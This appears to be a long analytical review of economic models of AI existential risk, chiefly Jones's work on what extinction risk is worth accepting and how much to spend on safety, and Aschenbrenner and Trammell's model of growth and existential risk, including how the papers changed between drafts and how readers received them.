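| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
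| 2% | Never run | Never run | Never run |

Under log utility, a safer AI leads the society to accept more total risk, because the society leaves the AI on for much longer. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the AI would run for 940 years, by which time consumption would have grown by a factor of more than 10^40. That is a good reason to distrust log utility at such extremes. Total risk varies much less in the other two columns. With gamma at 2, it is at most about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

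### Why gamma matters so much

When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling. In Jones's calibration with gamma at 2, life at today's American standard of living is worth 6 units and life with infinite wealth is worth 7. With gamma at 3, the ceiling is 6.5. More growth can therefore add little to utility, while extinction would lose all 6 units.

The value of a year of life therefore reaches 10 much sooner than under log utility. With gamma at 2, the society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57%. With gamma at 3, it stops after less than two and a half years.

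Jones checked this against extreme growth. In a second model, society either adopts AI permanently or rejects it permanently, and the extinction risk comes once, at adoption. The model calculates the highest risk worth taking. With gamma at 2, this cutoff is 4.9% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and only 7.1% if AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

With log utility or anything less cautious, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones called this "unappealing" and noted that economists mostly assume more risk aversion than that anyway (a gamma above 1). It was sensible to reject an assumption because of its implications, but it means he used a prior judgement about acceptable risk to choose among versions of his model, so the log result was unlikely to change that judgement.

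The cautious versions also give implausible results at low incomes. With gamma at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to the US average. This falls below zero, the value assigned to being dead, for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year. A large share of the world's population lives on less than that and plainly prefers to stay alive. The formula may describe rich countries fairly well, but it can't be used to decide what risks the world as a whole should take.

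The ceiling may also rise. Trammell has pointed out that an infinitely rich person today can live better than one could have a thousand years ago, because they can buy better medicines and other products. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff for infinite wealth would rise from 7% to about 16%. The low cutoffs depend on the assumption that AI gives people more consumption without making new kinds of good life possible.

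### Lives against lives

Longer life is the most obvious of those new goods, and it produced Jones's second surprise. An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. He supposed that it cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs changed as follows:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
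| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The limit on how much people benefit from more consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones says that ordinary deaths and extinction are "in the same units", because to an individual both are a chance of dying. Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, summarized a lecture he gave in May 2023 and described the trade as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption.

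This result hardly depends on the economics of growth. Suppose every year of life is equally good, and the model discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% a year for the risk of death. The future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50, so 25% is the break-even risk.

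Smaller medical gains justify proportionally less risk, so an AI that cut deaths by a tenth would be worth a 5% risk of extinction. Jones also assumes that death rates fall as soon as society adopts the AI. If they halved only after twenty years of trials and hospital building, the break-even risk would be 18%. The direction of the result is therefore solid, but its size depends on a guess about medicine, which the paper supports only with examples such as protein folding and drug discovery.

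That guess could change the conclusion for people who think the danger is moderate. With gamma at 2, Carlsmith's estimate of above 10% is over the cutoff if AI brings only growth, but well under it if AI also halves deaths. The superforecasters' 1% is under every cutoff in the table. The comparison is rough because Carlsmith was estimating the chance that humanity permanently loses power, which wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

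### A surprise without a recorded starting point

Jones described both surprises to SIEPR. The first was that people with log utility would take "a one-in-three chance of killing everyone". The second was that halving mortality raises the risk cautious people would accept from about 4% to "25 percent or even more". He didn't say what numbers he had expected. The SIEPR article appeared a year after the May 2023 lecture, which already contained both results, so it doesn't show what he thought before he did the arithmetic.

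In a 2016 paper, *Life and Growth*, Jones had argued that richer societies may want to slow growth, or at least redirect innovation towards saving lives. This suggests he would have expected people to refuse large risks for more consumption and to accept larger ones for longer lives. Two of the new findings therefore extended that argument, and the log result, which didn't fit it, was the one he found unappealing.

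Jones told SIEPR that none of his numbers are predictions or prescriptions, and he writes in the paper that its purpose is not to answer whether society should shut AI down. The exercise may have changed his sense of which assumptions matter most, since a rough calculation about growth became a paper about gamma and medicine. But he hasn't said that he now thinks a 25% risk of extinction is acceptable, or that he used to think it wasn't.

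### How the result changed between drafts

The November 2023 version had a third surprise, which was that caring more about the distant future could make a society accept more risk from AI. Without medical benefits, lower discounting made the society more cautious. With gamma at 2 and infinite wealth, the cutoff fell from 7% to 3%, and it goes to zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halved deaths, lower discounting raised the cutoff from 30% to 91%.

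The cause was the model's assumption that births stay a constant share of the population, which meant that fewer deaths made the population grow faster forever. If the far future is given enough weight, that extra growth outweighs almost any danger now. Jones saw the problem and offered another example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population once, and the cutoff is 50%.

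Jones had already softened the conclusion. In his September draft, he wrote that mortality gains could make "any existential risk other than sure disaster" worth bearing. By November, he had changed the quoted phrase to "large existential risks".

Before publishing the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones (2024) changed how the model discounts the future. The new model has one discount rate for future generations and another for the later years of a person's own life. A society can therefore give full weight to its great-grandchildren even though people care less about their own distant old age. Tom Houlden explained the revision in a post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024).

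The four treatments give quite different answers to what sounds like the same question:

| How the model treats the future | Highest risk worth taking if AI halves deaths |
| --- | --- |
| 2023, ordinary discounting | 30% |
| 2023, very little discounting, births grow with the population | 91% |
| 2023 example, no discounting, same number of births each year | 50% |
| 2024, no discounting of generations, people discount their own later years at 1% | 25% |

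The last figure comes from the same 67-against-50 calculation. Each generation's lives are worth a third more with AI, and that ratio stays the same however many generations there are. So the second surprise still held after the revision, but the far more alarming 91% did not. In slides for an IMF talk in January 2025, Jones still gave 25% as the risk people would accept to cut death rates in half.

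### Would mortality never improve without AI?

People who worry about extinction often object that it would prevent all future generations from existing. Jones replies that those generations would also benefit from longer lives. If AI doubles the lifespan of every future generation, counting more generations raises both the potential loss from extinction and the potential gain from AI.

This reply depends on the model's strong assumption that a society that rejects AI has a death rate of 1% forever. Ordinary medicine never lowers that rate, and nobody ever builds a safer AI that could.

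An example in the September draft shows how much this matters. The world lasts 10,000 years, a million people are born each year, and AI raises the population from 100 million to 200 million by halving the death rate. Without discounting, the cutoff is close to 50%. If a world without AI would reach the same death rate 50 years later anyway, it loses only 50 years of an extra 100 million people. That is 5 billion years of life out of about 2 trillion, so the cutoff falls to about 0.25%.

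Somebody who gives full weight to future generations should therefore accept a 25% risk only if rejecting AI now means losing its medical benefits more or less permanently. With ordinary discounting, the break-even risk falls less, from 25% to about 16% if the same improvement would come 50 years later anyway. The second surprise mostly holds for people who care chiefly about the present and the next few decades, but mostly doesn't for longtermists.

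Jones himself raised a related objection, that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledged that many people think extinction is worse, and that the cutoffs might be lower if they are right. If a tenth of the population dies, the other nine-tenths survive and their descendants can rebuild. A society might care about that difference, even though an individual who considers only her own chance of dying has no reason to.

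Counting population growth as a benefit has the opposite effect, but rather too strongly. Houlden extended the simple model so that AI also makes the population grow. Each percentage point of population growth then cancels a percentage point of extinction risk. If both are 1% a year, the society never has a reason to switch the AI off, even though the society is almost certain to die out eventually.

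Houlden also notes that anyone who maximises expected welfare should keep accepting 50–50 bets between extinction and slightly more than doubling the world's welfare. After ten such bets, the chance that anyone is left is less than one in a thousand. A modeller can avoid this by giving each additional person less weight as the population grows, or by counting only people who are alive today. Choosing either is a moral judgement that data on AI can't settle.

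### Waiting for a safer AI

In Jones's second model, society chooses between adopting AI now and never having it. A risk low enough to make adopting AI now better than never having it can still be far too high to accept today if society could adopt it later instead.

In the simple version, a future without AI is worth 50 years of life. If AI halves deaths, a future with it is worth 67 years, provided it doesn't cause extinction. With a 20% risk of extinction, adopting AI now is worth 80% of that, or about 53 years, which is still better than never adopting it. But if ten years of safety work would reduce the risk to 10%, waiting is worth about 58 years. Waiting would be slightly better than adopting now even if the work only reduced the risk to 18%.

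In his September 2023 draft, Jones wrote that delay might be best even when the risk is below his cutoffs. In the November draft he added that at some point it may be impossible to reduce the risk further, and that calculations like his would then apply. That is a fair reply, but it means the 25% figure applies only at the end of a long safety effort and can't justify an early launch.

Waiting also looks better if the economy keeps growing without AI. Jones's simple model has no growth once the AI is off. Houlden added ordinary growth of 2% a year and let the risk build up over time. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, so the total risk worth taking fell from about 31% to 14%. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the society no longer ran the AI at all. Houlden calls the overall effect modest, which is true of his examples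 with 30% growth, but in Jones's best-known case it cuts the total risk worth taking by more than half.

Houlden also tested a six-month pause that reduced the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause helped only if people had nearly log utility and either discounted the future very little or got the larger reduction in risk. In one case it raised the value of the future by more than 3%. In most of the others it did slight harm because it delayed the growth.

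He then let the society choose the length of the pause. At first, cautious societies seemed to have no reason to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on a local optimum and missed better answers. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses in cases where the original had found none, so the first table's apparent finding about cautious societies was a product of the optimisation routine.

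The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours speed more strongly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which cites both Jones and Houlden. He considers only people alive now. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of annihilation was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

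Even so, he often finds it best to wait. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years. At an initial risk of 20%, it is eight months, or two and a half years if people discount the future at 3%. He thinks the most useful time to pause is after developers have just built such a system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself.

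Bostrom's model and the simple version of Jones's can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts about whether to delay launching AI. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its value each year, it will be about 18% after ten years. That is just enough to make waiting worthwhile when AI doubles lifespans. With 1,400-year lives, launching at once is better in Bostrom's model, because everyone who dies during the wait loses so much more. In both models, whether to wait therefore depends on how long people would live after a successful launch.

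### Nobody holds the switch

All these calculations assume a single planner who weighs everyone's interests and decides. Jones sets aside how anyone could shut AI down in practice. But he has pointed out that people should disagree about the decision even if they accept the same estimate of the risk.

Extra money is worth more to poor people, so they should be more willing to risk extinction for it. Under log utility, people in a country with a tenth of US consumption per person value a year of life at 3.7 years of consumption. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, Americans would never turn the AI on, while the poorer country would run it for 13 years and accept a total risk of about 23% for everyone, including Americans.

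Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should usually prefer an earlier AI launch than comfortable, secure people should, because they have less to lose by taking the risk and less time to wait.

The people who make the decisions may differ from all of these groups. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. In his January 2025 slides he added that some of the harm AI companies risk causing would fall on other people, and that the companies are racing one another. So even a company whose leaders had ordinary attitudes to risk would go faster than Jones's planner.

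That is a reason for some control over AI companies, though not necessarily for a pause. Bostrom warns that a badly designed moratorium could move development to less careful countries, hand it to militaries or become permanent. Jones has become more interested in how much society should spend on making AI safer, which doesn't require anyone to have the power to stop development.

### What readers did with it

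Readers of the paper seem to have responded mainly by building more models. Houlden thought it could influence how policymakers think about extinction risk, and hoped it would help effective altruists form rules of thumb. But he cautioned against taking his own extensions too literally, and didn't say the paper had changed his view. Bostrom used Jones's work in an argument he had been developing since at least 2003, when he published a paper on the cost of delaying technology.

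The mathematics adds to the verbal argument that people who are already comfortable shouldn't gamble their lives for more money but might for a longer life. It shows that the one-in-three figure disappears if the yearly risk doubles, and that the 25% figure depends on people never getting the same medicine another way. This makes the headline numbers less persuasive, which may partly explain why it is hard to find anyone who says they were persuaded.

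## Jones on spending: did a large number change any policy?

In his work on growth and extinction, Jones asked how much danger from AI people should accept. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumed that people will develop AI anyway and asked how much they should spend to make it safer. In most of the cases he tried, he could justify spending at least 1% of US GDP (about $300 billion) a year.

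That is about 3,000 times one estimate of what the world spent in 2024. There seems to be no public record of a government or funder changing a budget because of the paper. The model behind the larger figures appears to leave out most of the cost.

### A year's income for a 1% risk

Jones's short calculation values a statistical life at $10 million, as US agencies do. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000. GDP per person is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk. Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of income a year, and over ten years about 12%. Jones rounds these to 5–10%.

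Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large.

The comparison with Covid gives a smaller figure than the value-of-life calculation does. Scaling 4% of GDP up from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk gives about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. The comparison is also loose. The 0.3% doesn't measure the risk the country avoided, because 1.3 million Americans died despite the lost output. Jones acknowledges many limitations and says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In a 2020 model, he and two colleagues found that people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

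### What the short version leaves out

The $100,000 is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. It isn't an estimate of how much they should spend if the money removes only part of the risk. In slides from August, Jones (2025) calls the argument incomplete for this reason.

His full model therefore adds how well spending works, when the danger arrives and how quickly returns diminish. Society spends a share *s* of GDP on safety until the danger arrives, and consumes the rest. It should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

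*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 in the US. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious value for η. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend just under 1.8% of GDP.

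In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can reduce only half of that risk. A full year's GDP would halve that part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

The model's optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, a total of 1.58 years of GDP, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. In the model, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth of safety. At 15.8% of GDP, the next dollar buys only about $1.40 worth, and giving it up costs people about as much because they have already cut their consumption so far.

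Jones then changes one assumption at a time. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%. If the danger arrives in 20 years, the share falls to 10.2%, because society can spread the work over a longer period. If spending is less effective, the share falls to 7.2%. It also falls, to 12.5%, if spending is more effective, because society then needs less money to remove most of the risk it can remove. Caring about one future generation as large as today's population raises the share to 29.5%.

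### An average of 8% and a one-third chance of zero

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all.

| | Main version | Some concern for future generations | Initial risk of up to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
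| Simulations where zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations where at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero in a third of the simulations and averages about 12% in the rest, which produces the overall average of 8.1%. If the risk is tiny or money hardly reduces it, even the first dollar is wasted. But once the first dollar is worth spending, the best amount rises steeply, so fewer than 2% of the simulations give an answer above zero but below 1%.

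A government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth, and the average of the best budgets across simulations isn't necessarily the best single budget. The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that he is right. *Future-proofing*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article, overstated the result when it said that spending 1% was justified in "almost every scenario".

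### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The short calculation doesn't justify the spending in the main scenario. Spending 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over the decade. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000, less than the cost.

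The cause appears to be a mismatch of time periods. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but compares the value of life with one year's consumption instead of ten. This makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. The condition above has the same problem unless the spending lasts only one year.

Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best shares of GDP become:

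| Risk if nobody spends anything | Jones's equations | All ten years of cost counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Spending is now worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. In a rough recalculation of the main simulations, the optimal amount to spend is zero in more than three-quarters of them, up from a third.

This greatly weakens Jones's numbers, but it doesn't show that safety spending is a waste. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Optimal spending in his model is still enormous at those levels, but at the superforecasters' 1% it is zero, unless spending works better than he assumed or people also care about future generations.

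### Is effectiveness just a guess?

The strongest objection to the paper is that Jones had to guess how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, because nobody has measured it.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the 0.01 in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*. He called the paper "admirably bold" and agreed that economists shouldn't abandon an important question for lack of data. But he said the deaths and costs of Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what investing in AI safety would involve. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI, so safety is hard to treat as a separate purchase. For example, a rule that delays a dangerous system might require very little spending on salaries but greatly reduce growth.

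Jones usually replies to sceptics that the case for spending doesn't require a high risk. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that even a 1% probability would justify large sums. That is a good answer to people who think AI doom is unlikely, but it doesn't answer Lashkari, because a small risk justifies spending only if the money reduces it. Jones accepts this in the paper, where the best budget in the main scenario falls to zero if the money is five times less effective.

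In his August 2025 slides and again in May 2026, Jones said it was straightforward to justify a smaller budget of a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Ten years of that spending would cost $1 trillion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to save 100,000 American lives on average to be worth the money, which means cutting a 1% risk to about 0.97%.

Under the assumptions in Jones's main scenario, $1 trillion would cut the risk only to about 0.99%, so safety research would have to be roughly two and a half times as effective as he assumed. That is quite possible, particularly for the first projects, because he chose that effectiveness by imagining what a whole year's GDP could do. But settling the question would require evidence about actual safety projects, which his model doesn't contain.

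### What "shockingly large" says about his earlier view

Jones told Gilson that his numbers were "really shockingly large", and in the paper he called the 8% average "stunning". He also wrote that the question had at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. So he did change his mind about whether economists could say anything useful about it, and he said the experience of Covid had shown him how.

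The evidence that Jones changed his mind about whether to spend more is weaker. He gave no earlier figure, and in May 2024 he had already told Stanford GSB (2024) that "any investments in reducing that risk are really valuable". He had also seen this method produce a huge number before, in the 2020 Covid model. Most likely, he already favoured more spending and the new calculation raised his idea of how much. Some of that increase probably came from the mismatch of units, although the $100,000 in the short version doesn't depend on it.

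Jones's conclusion became more cautious between drafts, but the numbers stayed the same. In the January 2025 draft, he wrote that "it is optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios. In the March draft, he wrote that spending that much "can be justified". He also softened the claim that, even from a selfish perspective, "we should be spending significant amounts" to "we might", and added a reminder to multiply willingness to pay by effectiveness. He thanked several more economists in March, including Acemoglu, and their comments may have prompted the softer wording.

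The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the March conclusion. The $100 billion figure in his talks doesn't clearly show that he backed away from that conclusion either, because in January 2026, between the two sets of slides, he still told Gilson that the best amount to spend was at least 1%.

### Who acted on it

DT Next reports that the software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated global spending to reduce existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in 2024. That is about 0.03% of the $300 billion Jones thought he could justify, and 0.1% of his $100 billion figure.

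McAleese worked from grant databases, which may miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and spending has probably grown since. But even if the true figure is now ten times as high, it is only $1 billion. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that investment in AI will reach 1.8% of US GDP in 2026. Spending 1% of GDP on safety would equal more than half of that investment.

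In October 2025, Impatient_Longtermist took up the comparison in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, arguing that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the 2024 total. Impatient_Longtermist didn't describe a change of mind and expected few forum readers to be surprised that safety was underfunded. On this view, Jones's paper was valuable because mainstream economics could make the case respectable. The post also mentioned Cowen's demand for a model in a leading journal. Jones's paper doesn't meet that demand, because it takes the risk as an input and Cowen wanted a model that showed the risk was real.

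A commenter objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was writing for policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure to judge rules that protect Americans. Both points are reasonable, because a safety programme can pass the government's usual test and still be a poor choice for a donor who could spend the money anywhere.

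The argument has also reached larger audiences. Jones discussed AI's catastrophic risks in a September 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), and the New York Times covered the paper that November. A year later, the economist Justin Wolfers made his own cost-benefit case for AI safety in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), arguing that investors' possible losses from slowing down are small compared with the stakes for humanity. He doesn't mention Jones there, and economists can easily reach the same argument independently.

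No government appears to have cited Jones's recommendation on spending as a reason for a budget or a tax. The recommendation depends mostly on governments because AI companies are racing one another. Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, to pay for safety research.

If one did raise its spending, it would be hard to know how much the paper had contributed. Jones notes that Richard Posner in 2004 and Jason Matheny in 2007 had used the value of life to argue for spending heavily to prevent extinction, and that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley had shown that the case doesn't depend on valuing future generations.

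The clearest change since the paper came out is in Jones's job. He arranged to take leave from Stanford from 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic as a paid employee, according to his author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a later article. Anthropic approached him after he had finished that article, and he doesn't say in the note whether his work on safety spending played a part.

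## Aschenbrenner and Trammell on growth: did readers move too far?

Jones calculated what people at today's incomes should pay for safety. A few years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had asked how the amount people are willing to pay changes as they grow richer, and whether economic growth might therefore make extinction less likely. He concluded in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) that faster growth could raise the danger for a while and still improve humanity's long-run chances of survival. He was then at Columbia University and had a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Philip Trammell supervised the work.

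Readers praised the draft, and one warned that others were changing their beliefs too much because of it. But it is hard to find a reader who recorded what they believed before and after reading it. Changes in the paper itself are easier to see, because Aschenbrenner and Trammell rebuilt it and qualified its claims over the next six years.

### Why richer people buy more safety

Aschenbrenner's economy has one sector that makes things to consume and another that makes things to keep people safe. Each has workers, who produce, and scientists, who find better ways to produce. The hazard rate rises with total consumption, *C*, and falls with total safety output, *H*:

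hazard = constant × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

Suppose, with invented values, that ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. Doubling both consumption and safety output then raises the hazard by about 7%, while doubling safety output alone lowers it by 19%. An economy that keeps the same share of its people in safety work therefore gets steadily more dangerous as it grows, and it has to keep raising that share to bring the risk down.

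In the model, wealth gives people a reason to do that. With Jones's figures and a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption today, 13 times once people are twice as rich, and 69 times once they are ten times as rich. This holds even if nobody cares about future generations.

Early on, people would rather consume more than be safer, so the hazard rises with output. Later they move into safety work quickly enough to lower the hazard. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed the same shape for pollution. It may explain what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people can destroy themselves but don't yet spend much to prevent it.

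The curve doesn't always come down. If consumption raises the hazard much more strongly than safety output lowers it, and new ideas quickly get harder to find, eventual catastrophe can be certain in the model. The speed of growth then doesn't affect whether it happens.

### What speed changes

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 63%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts only 50 years, the chance falls to 39%.

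In Aschenbrenner's model the danger gets worse before it gets better, so faster growth also brings the worst years closer. In this invented case, the hazard is 0.5% a year for 50 years, then 1% a year for 50 years, then zero. Doubling the speed halves the length of both stages:

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk in the first 50 years | 22% | 31% |
| Total risk | 53% | 31% |

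Anyone who looked only at the first 50 years would think that speeding up was a mistake.

This arithmetic assumes that the danger builds up over time, as with nuclear weapons that could go off in any year. If the danger comes from each new discovery instead, speed makes no difference to the total risk. A hundred discoveries that each carry a 1% risk give a 63% chance of catastrophe, whether scientists make them in 100 years or in 50. Stopping early would lower that chance, because nobody would make the remaining discoveries.

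In a popular article quoted in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner put the argument more boldly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". One commenter thought the argument would probably fail if the peak in risk was high enough. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument, because an economy that keeps growing has to cross the same peak whether it grows quickly or slowly. But a high peak makes stopping before it more attractive, particularly to someone who cares more about the next few centuries than the next million years.

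### Enthusiasm on the forum

Aschenbrenner shared his draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2019, in a post titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Max Daniel, who had helped organise the fellowship, called it one of the most exciting pieces of research he had seen in years. Trammell was almost as enthusiastic. Benjamin Todd called it a great paper, though he had only skimmed it once. The forum also gave the post a prize, but the judges said they generally cared more about structure and clarity than about whether a conclusion was right.

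These comments were all praise, and two of the warmest came from people connected with the project. Nobody described an earlier view of growth and risk and then said the paper had changed it.

That November, Issa Rice asked the most probing questions. Rice was "pretty confused" about how growth affects existential risk, and noticed that Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually thought about the next 20 to 100. Over the first century, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction. Rice also suspected that if growth stopped, the risk would fall to nearly zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

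To show what a halt might achieve, Rice took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century and removed the risks that depended on future technology. That left a chance of between 0.3% and 4%. Another commenter pointed out that even 1% a century would eventually lead to extinction. Rice agreed that "near zero" had perhaps been the wrong phrase but kept the basic point, and this small change was the closest thing to a revision in the thread.

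Trammell then replied that most of Ord's figure came from developments Ord expected later in the century. Trammell guessed that if today's hazard was, say, 1% a century, most of it came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. Stopping growth might therefore lower the hazard from 1% to 0.8%, rather than from 20% to 1%.

He and Rice were discussing different quantities. Stopping would barely change the risk people face this year, but it would avoid most of the risk that Ord expects them to face this century. Trammell's reply does show that a permanent halt isn't safe. At a risk of 0.8% a century, a world that stopped permanently would have a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 8,700 years.

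In November 2020 a commenter called Buck wrote that others seemed to be taking the research "as a strong update". Buck was glad somebody had worked through the details, but thought a simple model like this probably shouldn't influence beliefs very much. Trammell and two colleagues also thought the model should move an undecided reader only slightly towards believing that faster growth lowers long-run risk.

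Buck may have been right about readers who didn't post their reasoning, but the thread doesn't contain the large revisions that would prove it. In January 2022, Jackson Wagner recommended the post for a review of the decade's best work but still wrote, "I'm not sure if I want more economic growth or not".

The record from later readers is similar. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019) shared the abstract, and its *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), posted when a new version appeared, added only "Self-recommending". The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, whose subtitle calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", used the new version to argue that going faster is often safer. This post is the clearest example of someone drawing a strong conclusion from the work, but it doesn't necessarily show that anyone changed their mind.

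### Who decides how much safety to buy?

Buck was repeating a criticism by Carl Shulman, whose ideas had also influenced Cotra and Davidson. Aschenbrenner's model treats the whole world as one person who decides how much to spend on safety by weighing consumption against danger. Shulman thought this was "assuming away approximately all of the problem".

He pointed out that a world that made decisions this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would have no reason to bomb itself. It would have prepared properly for a new coronavirus after SARS, and companies and countries wouldn't take risks to beat one another to advanced AI. In reality, even the largest country gets only a fraction of the benefit of making the world safer, and its politicians think about their own terms in office.

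Shulman concluded that cooperation matters more than wealth. If people could solve their cooperation problems, they could already have high consumption and very low risk. Otherwise, a rich country, like a poor one, may build dangerous weapons because it fears that a rival will get ahead. He argued that more patience might not help either, since people who care about the distant future have more reason to fight over who controls it.

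Aschenbrenner had to explain why risk should ever fall, and his explanation was that people will choose safety as they get richer. Shulman questioned whether anyone is in a position to make that choice, which is a stronger objection than the usual complaint that a model is too simple.

### Thorstad's objection and the rebuilt model

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, examined the argument in *High risk, low reward*. He considered it among the best reasons to believe in a time of perils. That belief matters because the expected value of the future depends heavily on whether risk falls. In his simplest model, the future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life if the risk stays at 20% a century forever, but almost a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1% a century.

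Thorstad's main objection was that Aschenbrenner had made consumption the source of danger. That assumption fits climate change, since burning more fuel produces more emissions. But most people who think extinction is likely worry mainly about AI and engineered diseases, and those dangers come from better technology. Thorstad saw no reason to assume that results about consumption would also hold for technology.

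He also doubted that moving people into safety work would always make the world safer. Present technology can't deflect a large asteroid, however many people work on the problem. Inventing a way to deflect one might increase the danger, because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Like Shulman, he doubted that societies would allocate their resources well.

The 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020), had kept the original framework and the same rise and fall in risk. The large change came in 2024, when Trammell became a co-author. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dropped the separate safety sector and made the hazard depend on the level of technology, *A*, and on *x*, the share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves:

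hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and give up the rest for safety, *x* falls to one half and the hazard halves.

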